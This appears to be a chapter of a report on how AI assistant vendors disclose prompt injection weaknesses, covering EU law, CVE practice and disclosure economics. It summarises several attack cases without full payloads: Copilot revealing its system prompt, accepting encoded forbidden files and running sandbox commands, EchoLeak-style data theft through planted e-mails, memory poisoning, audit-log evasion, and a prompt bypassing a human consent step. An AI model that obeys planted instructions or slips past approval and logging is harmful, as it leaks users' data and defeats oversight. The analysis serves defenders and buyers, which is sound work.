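In January 2026, the distinction between a vulnerability and a limitation became a subject of public argument after Microsoft rejected four issues that John Russell, a cybersecurity engineer, had reported in Microsoft Copilot. *Copilot and prompt injection security flaws or AI limitations*, a commentary by the security company TecnetOne, describes the issues. Russell could make Copilot reveal its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) through both direct and indirect prompt injection. He could also bypass its file-type limits by uploading a forbidden file in encoded form, and run commands in the isolated Linux environment that Copilot uses.

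Microsoft replied that the reports were out of scope under its published criteria. In a statement that Mynavi News carried from BleepingComputer's 6 January report, Microsoft gave three typical grounds for such a decision: no security boundary has been crossed, the effect is limited to the reporter's own environment, or the exposed information is low-privilege and Microsoft does not treat its exposure as a vulnerability. A security boundary is a separation that the vendor promises to enforce, such as the one between one user's data and another's.

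Russell answered that Claude, Anthropic's assistant, refused the same inputs that Copilot accepted, so the fault had to lie in Microsoft's checks and not in the nature of language models. The comparison supports part of his claim, because Microsoft could probably block a particular trick if a competitor does. But a model's resistance to planted instructions is a learned tendency, so Claude's refusal of Russell's inputs doesn't show that it would refuse different inputs from another attacker.

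OWASP's position on the system prompt, as TecnetOne summarises it, supports Microsoft's. The danger comes from developers putting secrets in the prompt or relying on it to enforce security rules, OWASP says in that summary, not from exposure of the prompt itself. An attacker can work out many of the rules anyway by watching how the assistant responds.

Microsoft's test is a sensible way to decide what its engineers must repair first, but the firm has the broader concern of what a stranger's e-mail could do. A researcher who has shown only that the assistant obeys hidden text may not have shown that data can leave, and somebody else may later find the missing step. A vendor that judges each report separately can therefore reject one that describes part of a serious attack. CPO Magazine's *“SearchLeak” Copilot Vulnerability Chain* describes an attack on Copilot that combined three flaws, none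 especially worrying on its own, to steal data. Microsoft rated the combined attack critical.

### Microsoft's severity classification for AI flaws

The criteria to which Microsoft referred include a public table that rates AI flaws by their effect. Microsoft defines prompt injection there as the ability to inject instructions that cause unintended output "resulting in a specific security impact". In the version available in June 2026, two outcomes have high ratings:

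- **Critical:** the attacker can extract another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything.
- **Important:** the attacker can do the same, but the user has to click at least once.

If a planted e-mail made the firm's assistant send out a file on its own, the flaw would be rated critical by this standard. If an employee first had to approve the message, the flaw would probably be rated important. A planted e-mail that only changed a summary, for instance by altering a supplier's bank details, would come under a separate entry for manipulated output, even if the firm then paid the wrong account. The assessor can borrow the distinction between attacks that need a click and attacks that don't, but should rate each outcome by the firm's own losses.

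Microsoft has changed the classification since introducing it in 2023 in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*. The 2023 version counted an injected instruction as a vulnerability if it substantially changed the model's behaviour, for example by making it perform a completely different task. The current version requires a security impact. The 2023 version also listed system prompt extraction as a type of vulnerability, which the current version explicitly excludes. In 2023 Microsoft already excluded attacks that affected only the attacker, so that part of its answer to Russell was not new.

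The rules for payment add further exclusions. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* offers between $100 and $30,000 for flaws in the consumer versions of Copilot. A complete report of a critical flaw in the category that includes prompt injection earns $8,000, compared with $30,000 for ordinary code injection. Microsoft typically pays nothing for prompt injection that affects only the attacker, flaws already known to the wider security community, or patterns for which it is working on a broad mitigation.

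Such terms are normal for a bounty, since no company wants to pay repeatedly for the same discovery. But they can easily exclude a publicly known class of attack that has no full fix. Researchers therefore have a financial reason to look for a new route to another user's data, and much less reason to document how susceptible Copilot remains to a known attack.

In the same month as the dispute, Microsoft accepted a report of another attack that relied on prompt injection. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes how Reprompt let an attacker extract a victim's data after the victim clicked a genuine Copilot link, even if the victim then closed the chat. Microsoft fixed the flaw, which did not affect business customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot. Reprompt met Microsoft's test for a vulnerability because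 it gave the attacker somebody else's data.

### A fix without an announcement

In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio found a different kind of flaw, one that doesn't require an outsider to plant anything. When Microsoft 365 Copilot summarises a document, it normally adds an entry to the customer's audit log, which records who has opened which file. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that if a user asked Copilot to leave out the link to the document, no entry would appear in the log. A dishonest employee could use this to read files unnoticed, and Korman believed that it also happened by accident. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), a separate commentary from Office 365 for IT Pros, also describes a gap in the audit records for files that Copilot used.

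Korman reported the flaw on 4 July, and by 10 July he noticed that Copilot's behaviour had changed. On 2 August Microsoft told him the full fix would arrive on 17 August. He asked when it would issue a CVE identifier, the public reference number for a known flaw. By his account, Microsoft first answered that it issues identifiers only when customers need to act, and that this fix would reach them automatically. When he objected that this was not Microsoft's policy, it explained that it had rated the flaw "important", not "critical". On 14 August it told him it had no plans to inform customers.

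Microsoft had publicly committed in *Toward greater transparency* (2024) to issuing CVE entries for flaws in its cloud services. The Stack's *Microsoft pushes patches for a trio of critical Azure vulnerabilities* describes the commitment as covering flaws that require no action from the customer. The first reason Microsoft gave Korman is hard to reconcile with that commitment. He concedes that the second reason, the severity rating, is consistent with the policy, but he disagrees with a rule that depends on the rating alone.

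Korman has the stronger argument about this case, at least if his account of it is complete. Microsoft could repair Copilot without its customers' help, but the repair would not restore entries missing from their old logs. A company that later relied on those logs in an investigation would need to know about the gap. Even when a vendor fixes a flaw automatically, a buyer still needs to know whether the flaw leaves anything for the customer to check.

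The severity rule could also matter for prompt injection. Microsoft rates an attack that steals another user's data after one click as important, not critical. If Microsoft applied the rule it described to Korman, it could fix such a flaw in its cloud service without a CVE entry. So even for a vendor with detailed public rules, an assessor can't treat the CVE catalogue as a complete list of what the vendor has fixed.

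### What a CVE entry and CWE-1427 record

Organizations authorized to assign CVE numbers are called CNAs, and some vendors are CNAs for their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, cover deciding whether something is a vulnerability and assigning it a CVE number in separate sections. A vendor that decides a planted instruction exploited no vulnerability will normally see no reason to assign a CVE number.

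A typical entry in the catalogue comes from GitLab, a platform for software developers. GitLab published it on 13 October 2026 for a flaw that let a logged-in user place content in an AI agent's instructions, which could lead the agent to run commands under other people's names. The entry lists the affected versions, the three versions that contain the fix, a severity score of 7.3 out of 10 and the GitLab employee who found the flaw. Customers can check their version against the list and upgrade.

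The entry also assigns the flaw to CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", a category in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which lists the types of error that lead to vulnerabilities. GCVE's database page of the same name, which collects the entries, defines the category as errors in which a product builds prompts from outside data in a way that keeps the model from distinguishing the user's input from the developer's directives.

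That wording comes close to describing the whole attack class, but it attributes the failure to how the product constructs its prompts. The NCSC argues that no way of constructing them creates an enforced boundary. Read strictly, the category might therefore apply to every product that passes outsiders' text to a current model. But the page lists only products for which somebody has filed a specific flaw, so its 19 entries in mid-October 2026 don't show how many products are open to prompt injection.

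The catalogue may list other flaws of this kind under different categories, since whoever files an entry chooses how to classify it. Wording also varies between entries. GitLab's entry does not contain the phrase "prompt injection", and neither does an October entry for MoviePilot, a media tool, although the MoviePilot entry describes malicious instructions in web content that lead a model to run commands. An assessor should search for the product's name and CWE-1427 as well as the name of the attack.

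Entries can also appear late or without the vendor's involvement. VulnCheck, a security company, assigned the number for a flaw in Context7, which supplies documentation to AI coding agents. According to the entry, the flaw became public on 5 March 2026, but the entry itself dates from 18 August. A firm that relied on the catalogue would have learned of the flaw more than five months after it became public.

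One of the entries concerns human approval, a safeguard the firm might choose. In August 2026 Amazon disclosed a flaw in Strands Agents Tools, its software for building agents, where a crafted prompt could bypass the human consent step and run code. Amazon fixed it in version 0.8.5. Human approval is a sound control in principle, but the vendor has to build it so that the model's output cannot switch it off.

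### EchoLeak and the flaws that followed it

EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is in the catalogue as CVE-2025-32711 and is one of the published cases closest to the firm's situation. An outsider could send an employee an e-mail with hidden instructions, and Copilot could then leak internal data without the employee clicking on anything.

Adir Gruss of Aim Security, which discovered the flaw, told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further security issues around the vulnerability in May. He said Aim waited until Microsoft had fixed everything before publishing its research in June. Until then, a buyer who searched for known flaws in Copilot would not have found this one. The delay protected customers from attackers who might have copied the method, but it also prevented customers from deciding for themselves whether to restrict Copilot in the meantime.

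Gruss worried that the same approach would work against other companies' agents, and he hoped the publication would make vendors with similar products "wake up". The CVE entry could not serve as that warning because it identifies a flaw in Microsoft's product. A customer of another vendor who searched for that vendor's name would find nothing.

The series also continued after Microsoft's fix. In June 2026 the company patched SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), the chain of three flaws that affected the business version of Copilot. McCann (2026) points out in *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path* that the patch left a broader AI security problem unresolved. The Varonis researchers who had found the chain published a full technical account days after the patch.

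Another case took longer to become public. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported on 19 August 2026 that Microsoft had learned of an attack chain called CoSnitch, now CVE-2026-24301, about eight months earlier, in December 2025. In one part of the chain, a web page that Copilot summarised could plant instructions in the victim's stored memory, where they remained even after a password change.

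Copilot's three entries in little more than a year may reflect the attention it receives and Microsoft's willingness to assign numbers as much as any unusual weakness. The firm's assistant has a clean record, but so would a smaller product that had the same weakness as Copilot and no researchers looking at it.

### Whether to publish a weakness that nobody can fix

When a vendor can repair a flaw, the researcher customarily keeps the finding private while the vendor works on a fix, and then both publish. EchoLeak was handled this way. The practice doesn't suit a security limitation, because there is no repair that would make publication safe, and waiting for one would delay publication indefinitely.

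One argument against publishing a working attack is that attackers could use it against every customer, and customers can't install a patch. Another is that if every product that gives e-mail to a language model had its own CVE entry for prompt injection, staff who monitor the CVE catalogue would receive thousands of near-identical notices with no fixed version to install. A vendor that is candid about a weakness common to the whole market may also lose sales to a less candid competitor.

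The argument for publishing is that customers can reduce the harm even where the vendor can't remove the cause. The firm could stop the assistant from writing to outside addresses, but only if it knows it has a reason to. Keeping quiet about the attack class gives little protection, because attackers have been able to read about prompt injection since 2022.

A vendor can resolve much of the disagreement by describing the limitation in its documentation, as in the example disclosure for the e-mail assistant, without publishing a working attack or filing a CVE entry. The commercial objection would remain, but it would weaken if laws and standards required all vendors to disclose the same things.

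*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010), a study of ordinary software, found that public disclosure of a vulnerability made its vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. The result supports publishing flaws such as EchoLeak, where a vendor can close a particular attack route. It is less relevant to the underlying limitation, for which no vendor has a patch, although public pressure might still lead to better defaults or clearer warnings.

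Vendors don't always fix a flaw after it is publicized, even when they can. Pistachio notes that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the gap in Copilot's audit log about a year before Korman did. Microsoft fixed it only after Korman reported it.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a reporting system designed for AI. The system would have a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a way to pass each report to all the companies it concerns. The form would cover flaws in a broad sense, so a report could be recorded even if it did not fit a vendor's definition of a vulnerability.

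Passing reports along would help most with weaknesses that products share because they use the same model. At present, a researcher who finds that a model obeys a certain kind of planted text may tell the model's developer, and the vendors that built on the model may never hear of it. If reports were passed along reliably, the vendor of the firm's assistant would at least receive the report, but the firm would still depend on that vendor to document the weakness.

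## What law and standards require vendors to disclose and buyers to check

Two European Union laws will require some vendors to warn customers about weaknesses such as prompt injection, but these duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest and may never apply to the firm's e-mail assistant. The AI Act's duty applies to AI systems used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, and the Cyber Resilience Act's applies to devices and to software that customers install or run themselves. Neither law names prompt injection in its rules on customer information, but both use general terms that could cover it.

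The AI Act binds any provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, even one based elsewhere (Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A vendor's duties therefore depend less on its location than on the purpose for which it sells the assistant and its method of delivery.

### The AI Act's instructions for high-risk systems

The AI Act calls the company that supplies an AI system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply complete, correct and clear instructions. These must state the level of cybersecurity that the provider tested the system against and that the deployer can expect, and describe "any known and foreseeable circumstances that may have an impact" on that level.

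An instruction planted in an e-mail fits this wording well, because the attack is so well known that a provider could hardly call it unforeseeable. The wording also does not require that anyone has already attacked the product. The instructions for use must also cover human oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the system's logs. A deployer would therefore get some of the information the firm lacks about what the vendor expects its customers to do.

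The deployer might still not get an attack success rate. The European Commission's *Article 15*, which contains the Act's security rules, requires providers to declare their accuracy metrics but does not explicitly require them to declare security metrics, so a provider might argue that a general description of its security testing is enough.

Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Its list of attacks specific to AI includes tampering with training data or with components used in training, inputs designed to make a model commit a mistake (which the Act calls adversarial examples or model evasion), attacks on confidentiality, and "model flaws". The list doesn't name prompt injection, but a hidden instruction is an input designed to make the model do the wrong thing, and using one to steal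 files would be an attack on confidentiality. A vendor could object, as Microsoft did in the Copilot dispute, that a particular result crosses no security boundary and is not a vulnerability. That objection would be harder to sustain under Article 15 because the list is so broad.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), postponed them days before that date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

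- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services;
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

An assistant for ordinary office correspondence doesn't belong to any of those fields, so Articles 13 and 15 would probably not bind the firm's vendor even after 2027. But employment is one of the listed fields, so the provider of the recruiter's CV-scoring software would probably have to explain that text a candidate hides in a CV could affect the score.

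The firm should therefore be careful about new uses. For example, the Act treats ranking job applicants as high-risk, and the vendor would not have written the general e-mail assistant's instructions for that purpose. The firm should take legal advice before its staff use the assistant this way, because a company that makes such a change to an AI system's purpose can take on the provider's duties.

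Article 50, one of the AI Act's transparency rules, has applied since 2 August 2026 and may cover the assistant. According to the European Commission, it requires providers to tell people when they are interacting directly with an AI system and to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. A vendor can meet both requirements without telling anyone about prompt injection, so a buyer learns nothing about the attack from the words "compliant with AI Act transparency rules" on a trust page.

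### The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to warn users

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) comes closer to the firm's problem. Its opening recital lists users' poor access to security information among the reasons for the law, since this prevents them from choosing secure products and using them securely. Under point 5 of Annex II, the information accompanying a product must cover any known or foreseeable circumstance that "may lead to significant cybersecurity risks" when the customer uses the product as intended or misuses it in a foreseeable way.

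Under the Act, a product's intended purpose depends partly on the vendor's sales material. If the vendor advertises an assistant that handles incoming mail, reading strangers' e-mails is part of the intended purpose, so the vendor couldn't attribute an attack through such an e-mail to unusual use.

The vendor has more room to argue about whether a risk is "significant". The European Union defines a significant cybersecurity risk as one that can be assumed, from its technical characteristics, to have a high likelihood of an incident that could have a severe impact. A vendor with a good filter might omit the warning on the grounds that the likelihood is low. A customer who disagrees doesn't need to show that an attack has already happened, because the definition depends on what can be assumed from the technology. The case for a warning is strong for an assistant that reads outsiders' text,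 can open confidential files and can send messages without approval, and weaker for one that only drafts replies. The Act gives no percentage for "high likelihood", so the cases in between are uncertain.

Annex II also requires instructions for using the product securely throughout its life and information on how changes to the product can affect data security. Those changes could include a customer connecting the assistant to another tool. The vendor must write all of this clearly and keep it available for at least ten years.

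The company that markets the product under its own name has these duties, even if someone else developed it. A vendor therefore can't leave the warning to the developer of the underlying model. The vendor must also take care that components from other companies don't compromise the product, and must report any vulnerability it finds in a component to the company that maintains it. This reporting duty should make a researcher's report less likely to get lost between the vendor and the model's developer.

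The vendor must document an assessment of the product's cybersecurity risks in a technical file. Authorities can request that file, but the Act gives the firm no right to see the assessment. The firm may still ask for it, since a recital confirms that any organisation can set stricter requirements for the products it buys.

### Selling a product with a known weakness

Read literally, another of the Act's requirements appears to bar a vendor from selling the assistant if the vendor knows that it sometimes obeys planted e-mails. Annex I requires products to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", and the European Union defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. The definition makes no exception for weaknesses that nobody can fix. A vulnerability is exploitable if an attacker could use it effectively under practical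 conditions.

That reading is probably too strict, because the requirement applies "where applicable" and on the basis of the vendor's risk assessment. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the European Commission accepts in its July 2026 guidance on the Act that vendors cannot eliminate all risk. A vendor may sell a product if it has dealt with the remaining risk well enough to meet the Act's requirements, but it can't use its own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs to decide what is enough. If the available safeguards aren't enough, the vendor may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose.

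For the assistant, that could mean requiring approval before it writes to outside addresses. This is close to the NCSC's advice on remaining risk, except that the Act requires the vendor to decide before the customer has to. But the guidance is not binding, and a court could take a stricter view.

Orrick also writes that, under the guidance, a vendor whose product's characteristics make a requirement hard to meet should explain the constraint, the associated risk and the measures it has taken. The instructions for users are one place to do so. The passage concerns complex systems that are difficult to modify, but the approach would also suit prompt injection. A vendor that relied on this approach to justify selling the assistant would find it hard to defend instructions that never mentioned the attack.

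### How far the Act covers cloud services

Many AI assistants run on the vendor's servers, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers such services only in part. According to Orrick, the guidance requires that, for software to be covered, customers can download, install or otherwise receive it and run it on their own systems. Software that runs remotely is generally outside the Act. But if a covered product needs remote processing to perform one of its functions, and the manufacturer developed that processing or had it developed, the Act covers that processing too.

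The firm's position therefore depends on how its employees reach the assistant:

- **Through a web page.** The vendor runs all the software, so the Act probably doesn't apply.
- **Through an app.** DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) cites the Commission's example of a mobile app from an app store, which the Act covers. If the app can't work without the vendor's servers, the Act covers the processing on those servers too.
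- **Through an app that uses another company's hosted model.** The vendor remains responsible for the app. The model service is probably outside the Act, because the European Union excludes cloud services developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility.

The Act covers a browser with a built-in agent, such as OpenAI's Atlas, because it is installed software, and it lists browsers among the "important" products that need a stricter assessment before sale. The firm's assistant could be vulnerable to the same attack through the same e-mail but fall outside the Act because employees open it in a browser tab instead of installing it.

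An assessor can take advantage of this uneven coverage. A vendor that offers both a web version and a mobile app will have to prepare user information for the app. Once that duty applies, a firm that uses only the web version should check the app's documentation for the warning, then ask the vendor whether the two versions differ.

Most of the Act's duties apply from 11 December 2027, but products launched earlier may not need the new user information at once. Orrick explains that a vendor places software on the market when it first supplies it. Later downloads of the same version don't count as new placements, and an update counts only if it is a "substantial modification", for instance by changing the product's purpose or greatly altering its cybersecurity risk. An assistant launched in 2026 might therefore still have no Annex II warning in 2028. If an update then let the assistant automatically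 send what it had previously only drafted, the change would probably be substantial, and the vendor would have to provide the new user information.

Cloud services outside the Act may fall under NIS2, an EU directive on the security of important organisations and services. According to the European Union, it covers cloud providers of medium size or larger, so a small vendor may be outside both laws. NIS2 mainly governs how a provider manages its own security and reports incidents, and it has no equivalent of the Annex II list of what a product's instructions must say.

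### Reporting attacks and fixes

Since 11 September 2026, the part of the Cyber Resilience Act already in force has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents (Jones Day, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). The duty extends to covered products that were already on the market.

A manufacturer must report an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must give an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller account within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. For a severe incident, it is due within a month of the 72-hour report. The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the problem and what they can do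 to limit the harm. The Act doesn't set a deadline in hours for informing users, but if the manufacturer is too slow, the response teams may inform them instead.

This duty would not have required a warning about EchoLeak just because researchers had found it. The European Union counts a vulnerability as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor used it without the system owner's permission. OpenAI's test in which an agent sent a resignation letter would not qualify either, because the company was attacking its own product. If a vendor has reported nothing under this rule, that may mean only that nobody has detected a real attack.

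A vendor may have to report a successful real attack even if it calls prompt injection a limitation. An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect sensitive data or important functions. If an outsider used a planted e-mail to obtain a client's contracts through a covered version of the assistant, the vendor would probably have to report the incident, even if it believed the model had behaved as expected.

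From December 2027, manufacturers must also publish information about vulnerabilities once a security update is available, including a description, the affected product, the severity and the effects. In justified cases, they may delay publication until users have had a chance to install the update. The European Union makes no exception for flaws below a certain severity or for fixes that arrive automatically. Korman says Microsoft gave those two reasons for not disclosing the flaw in Copilot's audit log. Neither would be enough for a covered product, though Copilot's cloud service might not be one.

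The requirement to publish applies only to vulnerabilities that the manufacturer has fixed. The manufacturer would not have to publish a notice about the underlying susceptibility to planted text, so customers would have to rely on the warning in the user information.

Manufacturers will also need a disclosure policy and a contact address for researchers. Many of the AI vendors in Piao and colleagues' sample had no reporting channel, and those that sell covered products will have to create one. Manufacturers will also have to test security regularly. Orrick reports that repeating the same tests will not be enough, because manufacturers must check whether new threats require new tests. That should discourage a vendor from testing the assistant against the same planted e-mails every year.

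### Model developers and compensation for harm

If the vendor built its assistant on another company's model, it should know more about the model than its customers do. Since August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations. The requirement is general and doesn't mention prompt injection. The Article also doesn't require the vendor to pass the documentation on to its customers. But a vendor that says it has no information about the model's weaknesses should at least be able to say what documentation the developer gave it.

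Liability law can give vendors another reason to warn customers, because they may have to pay for harm that a warning could have prevented. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A court deciding whether a product was defective can consider its instructions, so a missing warning may count against the vendor. However, the directive compensates individuals for injury, damage to their property and loss of their personal data files. It would not cover the firm's loss of a contract or the cost of investigating a leak. For those losses, the firm would have to rely on its contract with the vendor and on national law.

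In the United States, a seller can be liable under state law for failing to warn of a foreseeable danger. These claims are strongest when someone has been hurt or property has been damaged. Courts often reject them when the loss is purely financial, which is the kind the buyer is most likely to suffer. Courts also have not settled when software counts as a product. Outcomes differ between states, so an assessor should get a lawyer's opinion before writing in the risk register that the vendor would be liable.

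The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, which can include leaving out information. The omission must matter to the customer's decision and make the overall impression misleading. A vendor that advertised its assistant as "safe to use with any e-mail" while knowing that planted instructions sometimes worked would risk violating the Act. A vendor that said nothing about such attacks would be harder to pursue, since the Act does not require sellers to list every weakness of their products. An assessor should therefore save copies of the vendor's security claims, which may matter more legally than the gaps in its manual.

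State laws on frontier AI, such as California's, are unlikely to help the firm. They target developers of the most powerful models and deal with catastrophic risks and serious safety incidents. A planted e-mail that extracts one company's files is far less serious, and the vendor of an office assistant is usually not a frontier developer.

### Voluntary standards

The United Kingdom has relied on a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI. ETSI, a European standards body, developed its baseline requirements for AI models and systems (TS 104 223) from that code. David C aligned his recommendations on prompt injection with the ETSI document. He addresses some of them to security teams and risk owners as well as developers, so a buyer who follows them can't wait for the vendor to bring up prompt injection.

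The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 gives vendors guidance on receiving vulnerability reports and publishing advisories. It is useful for judging how a vendor would handle a flaw like EchoLeak, but less useful for a weakness shared by a whole class of products. NIST, the US standards institute, also publishes voluntary guidance on AI security.

None of these documents binds a vendor by itself, but a contract, a regulator or a public procurement rule can make one binding. If a vendor claims to follow a standard, the firm can check that claim. The assessor should ask which edition the vendor follows and which of the vendor's documents meets the standard's requirements on informing users. A certificate that names the standard but not the product does not settle either question.

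### What regulators expect of buyers

Financial regulators have paid particular attention to companies that depend on outside technology. On its page about prompt injection, FINRA warns that a vendor's security protocols may differ from those a brokerage firm uses for its own systems, and that letting the vendor's AI reach the firm's other systems is inherently risky. The page creates no new duty and gives no instructions for a firm whose vendor refuses to answer questions. But a brokerage must still supervise its business when a vendor supplies the software, so it couldn't defend itself by saying that the manual never mentioned the attack.

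The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial companies since January 2025, is more explicit. A financial company must assess the risks of a technology supplier before it signs a contract, and it remains fully responsible for meeting its legal obligations afterwards. DORA doesn't mention prompt injection or prescribe what to do when a vendor's documentation leaves out a known attack. In practice, a bank considering the e-mail assistant would have to get the missing information elsewhere, limit what the assistant can do so that the omission matters less, or decline to buy it. If the bank signed anyway, it would need to be able to explain to its supervisor why the risk was acceptable.

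If the firm of 400 is not a financial company, neither text applies to it, but it still has duties to the people whose data the assistant can read. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires an organisation that uses personal data to protect that data with security appropriate to the risk and to use only suppliers that offer sufficient guarantees. An assessor can't confirm that a supplier offers such guarantees against prompt injection when the supplier's documents don't mention the attack.

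### Where a duty exists and where it does not

If the firm uses the assistant through a web page and only for ordinary correspondence, neither the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems nor the Cyber Resilience Act requires the vendor to tell the firm about prompt injection, so the vendor's silence may be legal. In the table, "the vendor" is the supplier of the firm's assistant.

| Rule | Who is bound, and from when | What they must disclose or do | Does it bind the vendor? |
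|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Providers of high-risk AI, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Tell deployers the expected level of cybersecurity and what may reduce it | Probably not, for general office use |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models, since August 2025 | Tell companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limitations | No, but it should receive the information |
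| Cyber Resilience Act, Annex II | Manufacturers, from 11 December 2027 | Tell users what may lead to significant cybersecurity risks | Only if the firm installs or runs part of the product |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturers, since 11 September 2026 | Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents to authorities and affected users | Only if the firm installs or runs part of the product |
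| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | No direct duty to disclose, but a missing warning can support a claim | Yes, but not for the firm's own business losses |
| FTC Act | Companies doing business in the US, already in force | Avoid misleading claims and omissions | Yes, if it sells there, but complete silence is hard to challenge |
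| UK code, ETSI and ISO standards | Nobody, unless a contract or another rule requires it | Follow good practice on AI security or on handling reports | Only if it has agreed to comply |
| DORA | Financial companies as buyers, since January 2025 | Assess a technology supplier before signing | No, the duty is the buyer's |

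## What a vendor's silence is evidence of

The firm's assessor has to find out whether the assistant is exposed to prompt injection and how well the product would contain an attack. The vendor's silence has little bearing on the first question, because exposure depends on the assistant's design. This assistant is exposed because it reads e-mails from strangers.

Containment means the safeguards that make an attack less likely to succeed or limit the damage, such as an approval step or a rule against writing to outside addresses. It is harder to observe from outside the vendor. A vendor with good safeguards has a reason to advertise them, so silence is some evidence that a vendor lacks them. How strong that evidence is depends on why vendors stay silent.

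### Four explanations of silence

| Explanation | What may have happened at the vendor | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The attack does not apply | The product gives no outsiders' text to a language model, so the vendor had nothing to document | A description or demonstration of everything the model receives |
| The attack is contained, but the vendor has not described how | Engineers built the safeguards and nobody wrote them up, or the security team keeps them private | A relevant setting in the administrator's console, a test report shared in confidence, or a trial in which the assistant cannot send a file outside the firm |
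| The attack is not contained | The vendor knows that planted text can misdirect the assistant and prefers not to publish it | A trial in which the assistant sends files out without approval, or a researcher's report of such a case |
| The vendor has not examined the attack | Nobody there has tested for it | No test date, no member of staff who can discuss the attack, or an answer about encryption to a question about planted e-mails |

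The attack plainly applies to an assistant that reads incoming mail, so three explanations for the vendor's silence remain. A trial tests the software itself, so it helps to show whether the product can contain the attack. It can't show whether the vendor has examined the attack, and for that the assessor needs to talk to the vendor's engineers. A lack of published results doesn't show that the vendor hasn't examined it. HubSpot, for example, commissioned a penetration test of Breeze but didn't publish the findings.

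The explanations can overlap. A vendor that has never considered prompt injection might sell an assistant that only drafts replies, because it hasn't built automatic sending yet. That assistant can't send out a file by itself, so part of the attack is contained by accident. The next release could remove this protection without anyone at the vendor noticing, so an assessor who finds a useful limit should also find out whether the vendor intended it.

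### The argument that silence means the worst

Economists have an argument, usually called unravelling, that buyers should assume the worst of a silent seller. It gets its name because silence stops being safe for one seller after another. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gave the standard versions.

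Suppose five vendors sell e-mail assistants that stop 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 out of every 100 planted e-mails. Each vendor knows its own figure, can prove it at no cost, and cannot lie. Buyers know the five figures but not which vendor has which, and they pay more for a better product. They value a silent vendor's product as if its figure were the average for the vendors that are still silent.

| Figures of the vendors still silent | Buyers' estimate for a silent vendor | Best vendor that gains by disclosing |
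|---|---|---|
| 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 90 |
| 10, 30, 50, 70 | 40 | 70 |
| 10, 30, 50 | 30 | 50 |
| 10, 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | None |

At each step, the best silent vendor is worth more than the average silent vendor, so it discloses, and the average falls for those still silent. Eventually only the worst vendor has no reason to disclose, and buyers who understand this will take silence to mean a figure of 10.

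The argument holds even with only one seller. Grossman imagines one who sells boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know the seller knows the number. If the label gives no number, a buyer can conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have written "at least three". If the seller writes "at least six", the box must hold exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed seven. Buyers assume the poorest quality consistent with what the seller has disclosed, so the seller does best by disclosing everything.

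Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism" and applies it to vague claims as well. If a salesman reports that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer might infer that it doesn't exceed the standard by much. By the same reasoning, if a vendor claims on its trust page to block "most" planted instructions, the buyer might infer that it blocks barely more than half.

An assessor can't simply rate every silent vendor as the worst on the market, because Grossman and Milgrom both state assumptions that don't hold for AI products. In Grossman's basic case, disclosure is truthful and costs nothing, and buyers can check it afterwards for free. He contrasts a statement of how many oranges are in a box with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to verify. "Industry-leading protection against prompt injection" is also too vague. Even a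 precise attack success rate is hard to check, because it depends on who designed the attacks and how hard they tried. Milgrom points out that his buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which an assessor reading a manual can't do.

### Vendors that do not know

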